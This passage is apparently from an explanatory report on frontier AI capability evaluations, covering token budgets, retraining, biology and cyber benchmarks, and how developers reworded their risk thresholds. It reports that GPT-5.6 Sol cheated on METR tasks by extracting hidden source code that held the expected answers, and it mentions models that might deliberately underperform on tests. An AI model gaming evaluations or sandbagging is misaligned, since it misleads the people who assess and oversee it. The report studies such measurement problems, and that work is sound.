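| Gain from a better model | 3 times | 3.5 times | |

Giving the recent model 20 times as many tokens lengthened its horizon sixfold, while switching to the best models on the same budget lengthened it threefold. AISI had estimated that the best models' horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sixfold gain (about 2.6 doublings) equals roughly a year of model progress, and the threefold gain equals about seven months.

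These figures are approximate. The 14-hour estimate exceeds the longest task AISI used to estimate time horizons, which took 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Only six of the tasks took eight hours or more. However, one of those six shows that a token limit can hide a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the other five every time with 2.5 million tokens, and it solved this one every time once AISI removed the limit.

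The comparison in the table does not apply equally to older models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests of older and newer models with larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI gave each model up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular gave each up to 1,000 turns. Both generations improved, but the older models improved less. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens before any model solved them.

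AISI explained that extra budget had rarely changed results until recently, because many models lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes or planned poorly over long tasks. It dated the change to November 2025, the month OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cyber. OpenAI had trained that model to do long tasks, an ability that tests with small budgets would miss. If OpenAI's tests had small budgets, they could have underestimated the model by much more than the 2024 tests underestimated GPT-4o.

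Attackers can also afford these larger token budgets. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators need to run many tasks many times, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

### What happened in a long simulated attack

AISI built a more realistic exercise called The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

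AISI ran GPT-4o on this exercise ten times, and also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, both models had at most 10 million tokens. That budget was too small for any later model to finish the exercise, so neither of these two could have been expected to. The test therefore does not directly show what GPT-4o would have done with more tokens.

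AISI let Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, use up to 100 million tokens, but its progress levelled off before it had used them all. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) thought the model had probably reached the limit of its ability. If Sonnet 4.5 could not make use of the extra tokens, the older GPT-4o very likely could not have either.

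Newer models completed much more of the attack on the same token budget. With up to 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts.

AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. That difference alone could easily be chance, but the later version also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, and the first version had never completed it. Anyone who retests a model therefore has to check whether the developer has trained it further since the first test, or they may mistake an improvement for an ability that the first test missed.

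### Why long tasks hide more than questions do

A factual question takes few tokens to answer, and a model that does not know the answer will seldom find it by writing more. In a long task, a model with all the necessary skills will still fail if its budget runs out before the last step. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to

*t*ᵇ

where *t* is the time a skilled person would take and *b* is between about 0.7 and 1. A task that is ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and in cyber these are often the most worrying ones.

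Extra tokens are also more useful when a model can get feedback. A model that writes an exploit can run it, see it fail and try again. Someone who asks a model how to fix a failed experiment can't find out whether the answer works until they return to the laboratory. A low token limit should therefore understate a model's abilities more in cyber tests than in written biology tests.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this more broadly, on six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared the models' scores at budgets typical of published evaluations with their scores at larger budgets.

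| Benchmark | Kind of task | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 tokens | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics, with tools | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks in a computer terminal | Up to 7.3 million tokens | 10 million | 1.3 |
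| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 |

At first, these results do not seem to fit the explanation. The models gained nearly 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of questions, but almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, where they used tools for long stretches.

The starting token budgets explain most of the puzzle. Evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, so the larger budget was less than twice as big. AISI found that performance on the two software benchmarks was about 25% higher with a budget of 10 million tokens than with 1 million. On HealthBench, however, the larger budget was 625 times the starting one and still made no real difference.

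The scoring explains some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Models could submit up to 999 answers to a question, and McFadyen and colleagues counted it as solved if any was correct. The gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they were not. An attacker who asks a biology question usually has nobody to check the answers. Still, models seem to have more hidden ability on hard reasoning questions than on questions that mainly test recall, and biology tests contain both.

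McFadyen and colleagues also found that dividing a budget among several separate attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks with tools. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's hacking in this less effective way, giving it several short attempts at each challenge. One long attempt, with software to summarise earlier work, might have helped when the model filled its context window, but would have helped less when it stuck to an approach that was not working.

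### How much could extra training add?

An attacker who has a copy of a model can retrain it, as well as write better prompts or buy more tokens. In August 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone could download and retrain. Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

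They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability stayed about the same. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised material, including laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. For cyber, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test.

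On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human experts. Almost any test would badly underestimate the abilities of a model that refuses. OpenAI had partly addressed this problem in 2024 by using versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o that did not refuse.

Training improved results less on tests where refusals were not the obstacle. Wallace and colleagues trained the model specifically to find faults in laboratory protocols, but it still could not match experts. It beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. Taking the most common of several answers did not help either. On external tests run with SecureBio, the retrained model performed about as well as o3.

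In cyber, the retrained model also did worse than o3. Wallace and colleagues briefly tried better scaffolds, which helped very little. This fits AISI's finding that models before November 2025 gained less from longer runs. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in biology or cyber.

Retraining gpt-oss was a demanding test of hidden ability, because OpenAI used its best training methods and the model still did not surpass o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The result is reassuring for cyber, where o3 was well below the threshold. In biology the margin was thin, because OpenAI had described o3 as on the cusp of High. With a somewhat more cautious reading of the same scores, OpenAI could have rated the retrained gpt-oss High in biology.

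The result is also hard to apply to GPT-4 or GPT-4o. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in reasoning before releasing it, so Wallace and colleagues did not expect more training to change its general abilities dramatically. An older model without that training might gain far more. But teaching GPT-4 to reason at length would change the model itself, so much of the gain would be new ability rather than ability that OpenAI's testers had overlooked.

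## How much did the models themselves improve?

Models improved greatly between late 2022 and April 2025 on biology tests that stayed the same. On one difficult set of virology questions, the best score more than quadrupled, to about twice the average for expert virologists. Models also went from completing software tasks that take a person a few minutes to ones that take a few hours. Some of these gains came from training models to reason at length, which makes it harder to distinguish a better model from better elicitation. By the end of 2026, biology scores were rising on some tests and falling on others, and many tests had little room left to show improvement.

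### Eight biology tests and 27 models

OpenAI changed its capture-the-flag tests too often for them to measure improvement reliably. In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, Justen (2025) avoided this problem by testing 27 models on the same eight benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Major developers had released the models between November 2022 and April 2025. He ran each benchmark ten times per model to average out chance. The questions covered molecular biology, genetics, cloning, virology and biosecurity.

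Justen found the most striking improvement on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), where the best score rose more than fourfold over the period. OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on it. Several models also matched or beat experts on other hard benchmarks, including one on planning cloning experiments.

Scores on some easier benchmarks leveled off well below 100%. Justen thought that models had reached the practical limit of these tests and that some of the official answers were probably wrong. If 10% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect model would score only about 90%, and the benchmark could not measure any improvement beyond that.

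### What the virology questions measure

Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) built the *Virology Capabilities Test* with dozens of PhD virologists. Its 322 questions test basic knowledge, tacit knowledge and the ability to interpret images. Justen used the text-only part.

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions that Götting and colleagues matched to their specialities. o3 scored 43.8% on the full test and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their specialities. These scores can't be compared with those from the virology test that OpenAI used for ChatGPT agent.

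An expert average of 22% sounds poor, but the scoring is harsh. In the multiple-response format, a question comes with several statements, and a person or model has to pick out all the correct ones to get any credit. Suppose a question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The expected score is then

*q*⁶

An expert who is right about 78% of the statements would score only about 22%.

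All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies improvement. On the same assumptions, a model that went from 68% to 86% accuracy on single statements would quadruple its score, from 10% to 40%, while its error rate fell by a little more than half. That is still a large improvement, and the scoring method has some justification in a laboratory, where one wrong belief about why an experiment failed can waste weeks.

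The comparison with experts is also limited because the test does not let virologists repeat an experiment, look at the cells again or ask a colleague, as they could in a laboratory. Beating them at written troubleshooting therefore does not make a model as useful as a virologist.

### Did reasoning training improve the models or bring out what they knew?

Justen also tried different ways of prompting the models, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester tells a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. He expected this to help, but it did not substantially improve on simply asking the question. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked this technique. Given Justen's result, the omission probably hid little of the models' ability on biology questions like these.

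Extended reasoning usually helped. Justen tested it on o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer directly or after extended reasoning. Both models had special training in reasoning. Developers do much of this training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its reasoning leads to a correct answer.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) allows a comparison between models with and without such training. Meta gave four open-weight models the same biology tests to find out whether its coding model, Code World Model (CWM), added to the risk from models anyone could already download. Meta ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting.

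| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 86.4% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 86.3% | Not given |
| Finding errors in lab protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 15.9% | 12.5% | 17.7% | 25.0% | Not given |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT, text only) | 27.3% | 25.7% | 23.8% | 40.7% | 22.0% |

gpt-oss-120b had no advantage over Llama 4 Maverick on the knowledge questions, but it was about 9 points ahead on protocols and 13 points ahead on virology. This is the pattern to expect if reasoning training helps a model use knowledge without adding much of it. However, the models also differ in size and training data, and the virology scores have margins of error of 6 to 8 points. CWM can reason before it answers too, and it only matched the experts, so reasoning training does not guarantee a high score.

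One could argue that this training is a form of elicitation built into the model. If GPT-4 already had the relevant facts in 2023 and only needed training to check and combine them, later training brought out an ability that was partly there. The first explanation, that early tests missed what models could do, would then account for some of the growth Justen measured.

For the ratings of 2023 and 2024, it makes more sense to count reasoning training as an improvement in the models, because a rating should cover what people could do with a model at the time. Judging by Justen's results, the people who tested GPT-4 in 2023 could not have made it reason like o3 with a prompt. Nobody outside OpenAI, including an attacker, could have given it reasoning training, because the company kept the model's weights.

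Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can add reasoning training later, using methods that did not exist when the developer tested the model. The developer cannot withdraw the copy, so it has to count the abilities such training might add as part of the risk of release.

Reasoning training raises a model's real ability, *a* in the notation introduced earlier, while too small a reasoning budget raises *g*, the part of that ability that the test misses. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the same model whether its extended reasoning is on or off, so a tester who leaves it off underestimates its ability. Reasoning training can also make under-elicitation worse, by enabling a model to benefit from a reasoning budget that its testers do not provide. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from extra tokens is consistent with this.

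### Longer software tasks

METR's time horizons measure improvement on a fixed set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are more relevant to hacking than to biology. Like AISI, METR defines them by how long a task takes a human expert, but its main figure is for a 50% success rate rather than AISI's 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works.

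METR calculates it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* after expanding the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and switching to new testing software.

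| Model | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 86 minutes | 101 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as GPT-4's in METR's original figures and about 61 times as long in the revised ones. The models were the same, so METR's choice of tasks more than doubled the apparent improvement.

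METR then found a mistake in its curve fitting. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it would still be about 49 times GPT-4's. The estimated task lengths are another source of error, since METR had human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. METR thought that allowing for this kind of error might lower the best models' horizons by roughly 30%, or possibly by nothing or by 60%.

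None of these corrections comes close to cancelling the growth, but they do make small differences between models unreliable. For example, Claude Opus 4's revised horizon was longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the plausible ranges overlapped widely (58 to 170 minutes for Opus 4 and 32 to 106 minutes for 3.7 Sonnet). Anthropic therefore could not have used METR's results to determine with much confidence how much its new model had improved on the previous one.

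METR also checked how much of a score came from the software around the model, by running three models on the enlarged suite with both its old and new testing systems. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes with one system and 5 with the other, and o3's was 116 and 119. Changing the system made little difference, whereas moving from GPT-4o to o3 lengthened the horizon about twentyfold. The two systems were fairly similar, so a much better scaffold or a far larger token budget could have had more effect. But the comparison makes it hard to attribute most of the growth to better software.

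### Sooner than experts expected

Specialists in biology and biosecurity had expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) collected predictions from 46 of them and from 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how various advances in AI would change that risk.

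The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. The institute then tested o3 with SecureBio and found that the model had already met the condition in April 2025, within months of the survey.

The forecasters were wrong by at least five years about a test they considered important, which is good evidence that models improved faster than specialists had assumed. Some participants, though, may not have known what models could already do. Anthropic, which could watch its own models improve, had come closer in 2023, when it predicted serious risks within two to three years.

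The risk of an epidemic did not necessarily rise fivefold in April 2025. People who expected this result in the 2030s may have imagined it alongside other advances, such as more capable AI agents or cheaper laboratory automation, not all of which arrived with o3. The estimate also depended on safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies prevented jailbreaks and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

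Most of the forecasters later lowered their risk estimates slightly after seeing the results of a trial in a real laboratory, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in the same month that the model met the forecasters' condition.

### Did growth continue in 2026?

SecureBio now publishes scores for models from nine companies, spanning more than three years, on a dashboard called *Trends in Biology*. It tests every model using the same process and settings, as Justen did for his shorter series. At launch, SecureBio reported that the best models had passed its expert baselines and that scores were still rising.

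SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, published in December 2026, was less clear-cut. It compared the model with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about ten weeks earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 3 points higher on the VCT and improved modestly on a test about dangerous human pathogens, but it did worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge.

Tests of longer tasks were no more decisive. In one, which measured whether a model could get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In another, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and its versions performed 78% to 107% as well as the originals.

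The two models were released only ten weeks apart, which makes the lack of a clear step up less surprising. On the full VCT, the best score rose from o3's 43.8% in April 2025 to about 61% in November 2026, or roughly 0.9 points a month, assuming the two scores are comparable. At that pace, the newer model should have gained about 2 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 3. Small steps like these can add up, as OpenAI had argued about ChatGPT agent.

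The lower scores elsewhere are harder to reconcile with steady improvement. Models may have stopped improving at some kinds of biology, at least for a while, or OpenAI may have concentrated on other abilities, but SecureBio's results do not show which.

Progress on general tasks was also uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements to include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

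Reinforcement learning may explain the difference. Developers can automatically check whether code runs or a mathematical answer is right, but they have no quick way to check whether a research idea is good. Training should therefore improve hacking ability more easily than the ability to invent a new biological threat. OpenAI's ratings fit this explanation, since by November it had rated GPT-6.2 Critical in cyber but only High in biology.

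### Leaked questions, full marks and refusals

Leaked questions are a serious concern for public benchmarks but less so for the VCT, which SecureBio keeps private. SecureBio also made a second version that is harder to solve with shortcuts, such as guessing from the wording of the options. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably contributed little to its score.

METR checked for the same problem by leaving out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the model was simply good at the few tasks responsible for the difference. Even the lower figure is more than 100 times GPT-4's horizon.

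Saturation, by contrast, hides growth. A SecureBio researcher said in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that many biology evaluations are "pretty much saturated". METR has a similar problem with software tasks and warns that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

More capable models can also find ways to cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so the result was a poor measure of improvement over earlier models.

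Refusals can distort comparisons of models' biology scores by more than a generation of progress. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved laboratories. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less often. On one set of questions about biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and refused 9.4% of the questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% and refused 29.2%. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model did not refuse gives roughly 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for GPT-6 Astra, so refusals can account for the entire 15-point gap.

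SecureBio leaves refused answers out of its scores. This is fairer, but models that refuse different questions are then scored on somewhat different tests. In an assessment of another unreleased model, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its benchmarks. If they refused mainly the hardest questions, their scores on the rest would be misleadingly high.

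Small differences in test set-up also affect scores. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on SecureBio's test of specialised biology from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the model could search the web and the models compared with it could not. The correction is almost as large as the VCT gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but far too small to explain the fourfold rise that Justen measured.

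## Did the standard for calling a model high risk change?

The standard did change, mostly in how much doubt developers were willing to accept. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology three months after rating o3 below High, although the two models scored about the same on most tests and OpenAI used the same version of its framework for both. The written thresholds changed too. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's new wording made high ratings easier to reach in cyber and mostly harder to reach in biology.

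### Similar scores, different ratings

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent the same four written biology tests it had given o3. The April results for o3 are in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. In the July card for the agent, OpenAI corrected one of o3's scores downwards and included a comparison by SecureBio on ten very hard biology questions.

| Test | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a threat | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
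| Virology troubleshooting (human average 40%) | Above 40% | Above 40%, no higher than earlier models |
| Protocol repair (median expert 42%) | 43% in April, below 42% after the correction | Below 42%, but higher than o3's corrected score |
| Tacit knowledge (80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80%) | Between the two | Between the two |
| SecureBio's ten literature-search questions | 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |
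| **Biology rating** | **Below High** | **High** |

The agent's biggest lead over o3 was on SecureBio's ten questions, which depended on thorough searches of the scientific literature. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each one correctly, it would get four or more right about one time in 20, so luck could explain the gap but probably doesn't. The choice of questions also helped the agent, because SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong. However, SecureBio chose 15 hard virology questions in the same way, and the agent failed those as o3 had, so its advantage seems to have come from better searching rather than knowing more biology.

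o3 was already giving expert-level answers before July. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reported that o3 outscored most expert virologists, but OpenAI had rated the model below High.

OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT agent was a different product, since it combined web research with a terminal and a browser it could operate itself, and that people misuse the whole product rather than the model alone. SecureBio's findings partly support this reply, since its testers thought better searching gave the agent some qualitatively new capabilities.

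Earlier models already had web access, though. OpenAI had tested o3 with a browser in April and found an uplift of 7% on the tacit-knowledge questions. Deep research, which was rated Medium, had been running multi-step web searches since February. The agent's ability to act on its own was newer, but OpenAI's invited specialists found this was its weakest area. OpenAI also justified the High rating mainly by pointing to many small improvements that had added up, rather than to the new tools.

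In cyber, OpenAI reran o3 on a harder set of hacking challenges, found minimal difference between o3 and the agent, and kept both below High. The biology and cyber decisions are consistent if a small improvement matters only near a threshold. OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of High in biology, but in cyber neither o3 nor the agent could complete a simulated network attack unless OpenAI supplied part of the code.

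### How OpenAI reworded its thresholds

OpenAI rated o3 and ChatGPT agent against the same thresholds, so a change of wording cannot explain their different ratings, though it could explain differences over a longer period. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described its thresholds as speculative. OpenAI expected to refine them, and replaced them in April 2025.

| Rating | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
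|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | The model helps anyone with basic training create a threat, or helps an expert develop a novel one | The model helps a novice with a basic technical background create a known threat | Harder to reach |
| Biology, Critical | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or completes the process without people | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the process without people | Harder to reach |
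| Cyber, High | The model develops high-value exploits for hardened targets by itself, or carries out such an operation from a detailed strategy | The model automates operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Easier to reach |
| Cyber, Critical | The model exploits unknown flaws across all software projects, or carries out a new kind of attack from a broad goal | The model exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out a new kind of attack from a broad goal | Easier by the first route |

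In biology, OpenAI's definition of a novice has stayed roughly the same since 2023, when its example was someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate course. But in 2023, a model that helped an expert develop a novel threat would have been rated High even if the threat was fairly weak. Since 2025, that kind of help has reached a threshold only if the threat is highly dangerous. A model that could guide someone with no training would have been Critical under the old wording but is only High under the new one.

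The change in baseline, however, can make it easier for a model to be rated high risk. The 2023 framework compared a model with existing resources such as textbooks and search engines. Since 2025, OpenAI has compared it with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. Suppose a novice would succeed at some task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 30% with last year's model and 35% with a new one. The new model adds 25 percentage points against the fixed baseline, but only 5 if last year's model counts as an existing resource. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from finding only a small uplift each year while the total keeps growing.

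The choice of baseline probably had little effect on ChatGPT agent's rating, because OpenAI ran no controlled trial comparing novices using the agent with novices using older tools. The baseline matters more as people's ordinary resources come to include capable AI models.

OpenAI also abolished the Medium level, which in biology had covered help for experts who wanted to reproduce a known threat. It had rated o1 Medium for that ability. In April 2025 it found that o3 had the ability too, but it no longer had a level for it. Three months later, OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent included experts creating or modifying known threats as an additional concern, which OpenAI said it had addressed before launch. OpenAI was therefore designing safeguards against a danger that its High threshold did not cover.

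The changes to the cyber standard may have affected ratings. In July 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High although it could not complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. The 2023 wording for High required either high-value exploits against such targets or an operation carried out from a detailed strategy, so GPT-5.6 might have been rated only Medium under that wording.

The case of GPT-6 Astra is less clear. OpenAI had shown that the model could break into a browser and an operating system, which falls far short of "all software projects". But both versions also allow a Critical rating for a model that devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal, and Astra arguably came close to that in tests. The new wording made a Critical rating easier to reach, but Astra might have qualified without it.

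OpenAI also changed what its ratings meant for releasing a model. Under the 2023 rules, it rated each model before and after adding safeguards, and a released model could never have a final rating of High. Since 2025, the rating has described the model's ability, and OpenAI can release a High model if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Safeguards could lower the final rating under the old rules too, so the practical difference is smaller than it sounds. But this change in what OpenAI rated explains part of the difference between the Medium ratings of 2024 and the High ratings of 2025.

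### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, set a broad ASL-3 threshold that covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with resources such as search engines and textbooks. In October 2024 Anthropic made the weapons threshold more specific, so that it covered models that could give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

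Anthropic applied essentially this threshold to both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so new wording does not explain why only Claude Opus 4 got ASL-3 safeguards. But the threshold was ambiguous. Anthropic's report on those safeguards described it in one place as help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon, and in another as help to create or obtain *and* deploy one. Under the first description, significant help with a single stage would be enough. This could matter for Claude Opus 4, because its uplift trial tested only plans for acquiring a weapon.

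Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. By July, its threshold for known weapons covered chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential, which is somewhat narrower than before, so it is harder to reach. For novel weapons, its example of a baseline is the best AI models of 2023, which is fixed in time like OpenAI's. The effect on cyber ratings is harder to trace because the spring 2026 version did not describe a cyber attacker.

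Google DeepMind's thresholds became less specific. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework and found that the company had replaced two cyber thresholds, which included numerical benchmarks, with one general definition. In biology, it had replaced references to scientific protocols and self-replicating agents with "uplift in reference scenarios". The vaguer wording could make a high rating easier or harder to reach, depending on which scenarios the company chooses. The new version came out in September 2025, so Google DeepMind issued the alert on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think under the old wording and judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the main threshold under the new wording.

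### Shown to be dangerous, or not ruled out?

A threshold describes an ability but does not specify how sure a developer must be that a model has it. One developer might give a high rating only if a model has more likely than not crossed the threshold, while another might give one unless the chance is 5% or less. If tests left a 10% chance, only the second developer would give a high rating, even though both have the same threshold and evidence and agree about how dangerous the model is likely to be.

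The 2024 ratings were closer to the first rule. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low because it had not found enough added ability to justify Medium. After the company released o1-preview, the analysis *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* argued that OpenAI's tests did not show that the model was unable to help a novice. Its criterion was whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice. A model that fails an easier task would probably also fail the dangerous one, but it could fail a harder task and still be able to do the dangerous one.

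By July 2025 OpenAI had accepted much of this reasoning. According to Fortune (2025), it activated the safeguards for ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence of the capability. But it had not adopted a general rule. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the 2025 policy "isn't much of a commitment" because it included too little about the level of assurance. A company that has not stated how much doubt it will accept can treat one model as below High and a very similar one as High without breaking its own rules.

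OpenAI's framework has one specific provision for doubt, which lets the company base its judgment on a conservative upper estimate of a model's ability if the model might deliberately underperform on tests. Anthropic's written policy was more general. It already required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which the company could not do so. Deciding what counted as "sufficiently far" still required judgment.

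The second rule produces more high ratings as tests become too easy. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that a new model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold. It runs a good test, which 90% of dangerous models would pass and 90% of harmless ones would fail. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1%

Now suppose models have improved so much that every dangerous model and 90% of harmless ones would pass the same test. If the model passes, the chance is

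(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 11%

The developer has learned almost nothing from this pass, but it can no longer get the chance below 5%.

| Result | Chance the model is over the threshold | Rating if "more likely than not" is required | Rating unless the chance is 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a good test | 1% | Not high | Not high |
| Passes a test that nearly all models pass | 11% | Not high | High |
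| Completes a realistic dangerous task, which 80% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones could do | 90% | High | High |

Biology in 2025 resembled the middle row. In April, OpenAI noted that its long-form test was "reaching saturation", and every model it had plotted on the virology test, including GPT-4o, scored above the human average. OpenAI planned to develop harder tests that better reflected real risks. Without such tests, a developer that gave a lower rating only when it could rule the capability out had to rate every new model high, even one no more dangerous than the last.

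OpenAI's April tests of o3 were no better at ruling out the capability than its July tests of ChatGPT agent, yet it determined that o3 did not reach High. Although saturated tests explain why OpenAI could not rule out High capability in ChatGPT agent, they don't explain why it treated o3 differently.

In cyber, OpenAI moved from the middle row to the bottom row within a month. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published between its first doubts about Astra and its firm finding, described "preliminary evidence" that the model might be Critical. Astra's final rating would have been the same under either rule, but GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High only as a precaution, might not have been rated High under the rule that required stronger evidence.

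### Safeguards prepared in advance

A developer's willingness to be cautious also depends on what caution costs. Let *p* be the chance that a model is over the threshold, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. On average, the safeguards are worth having if

*p* > *C* / *H*

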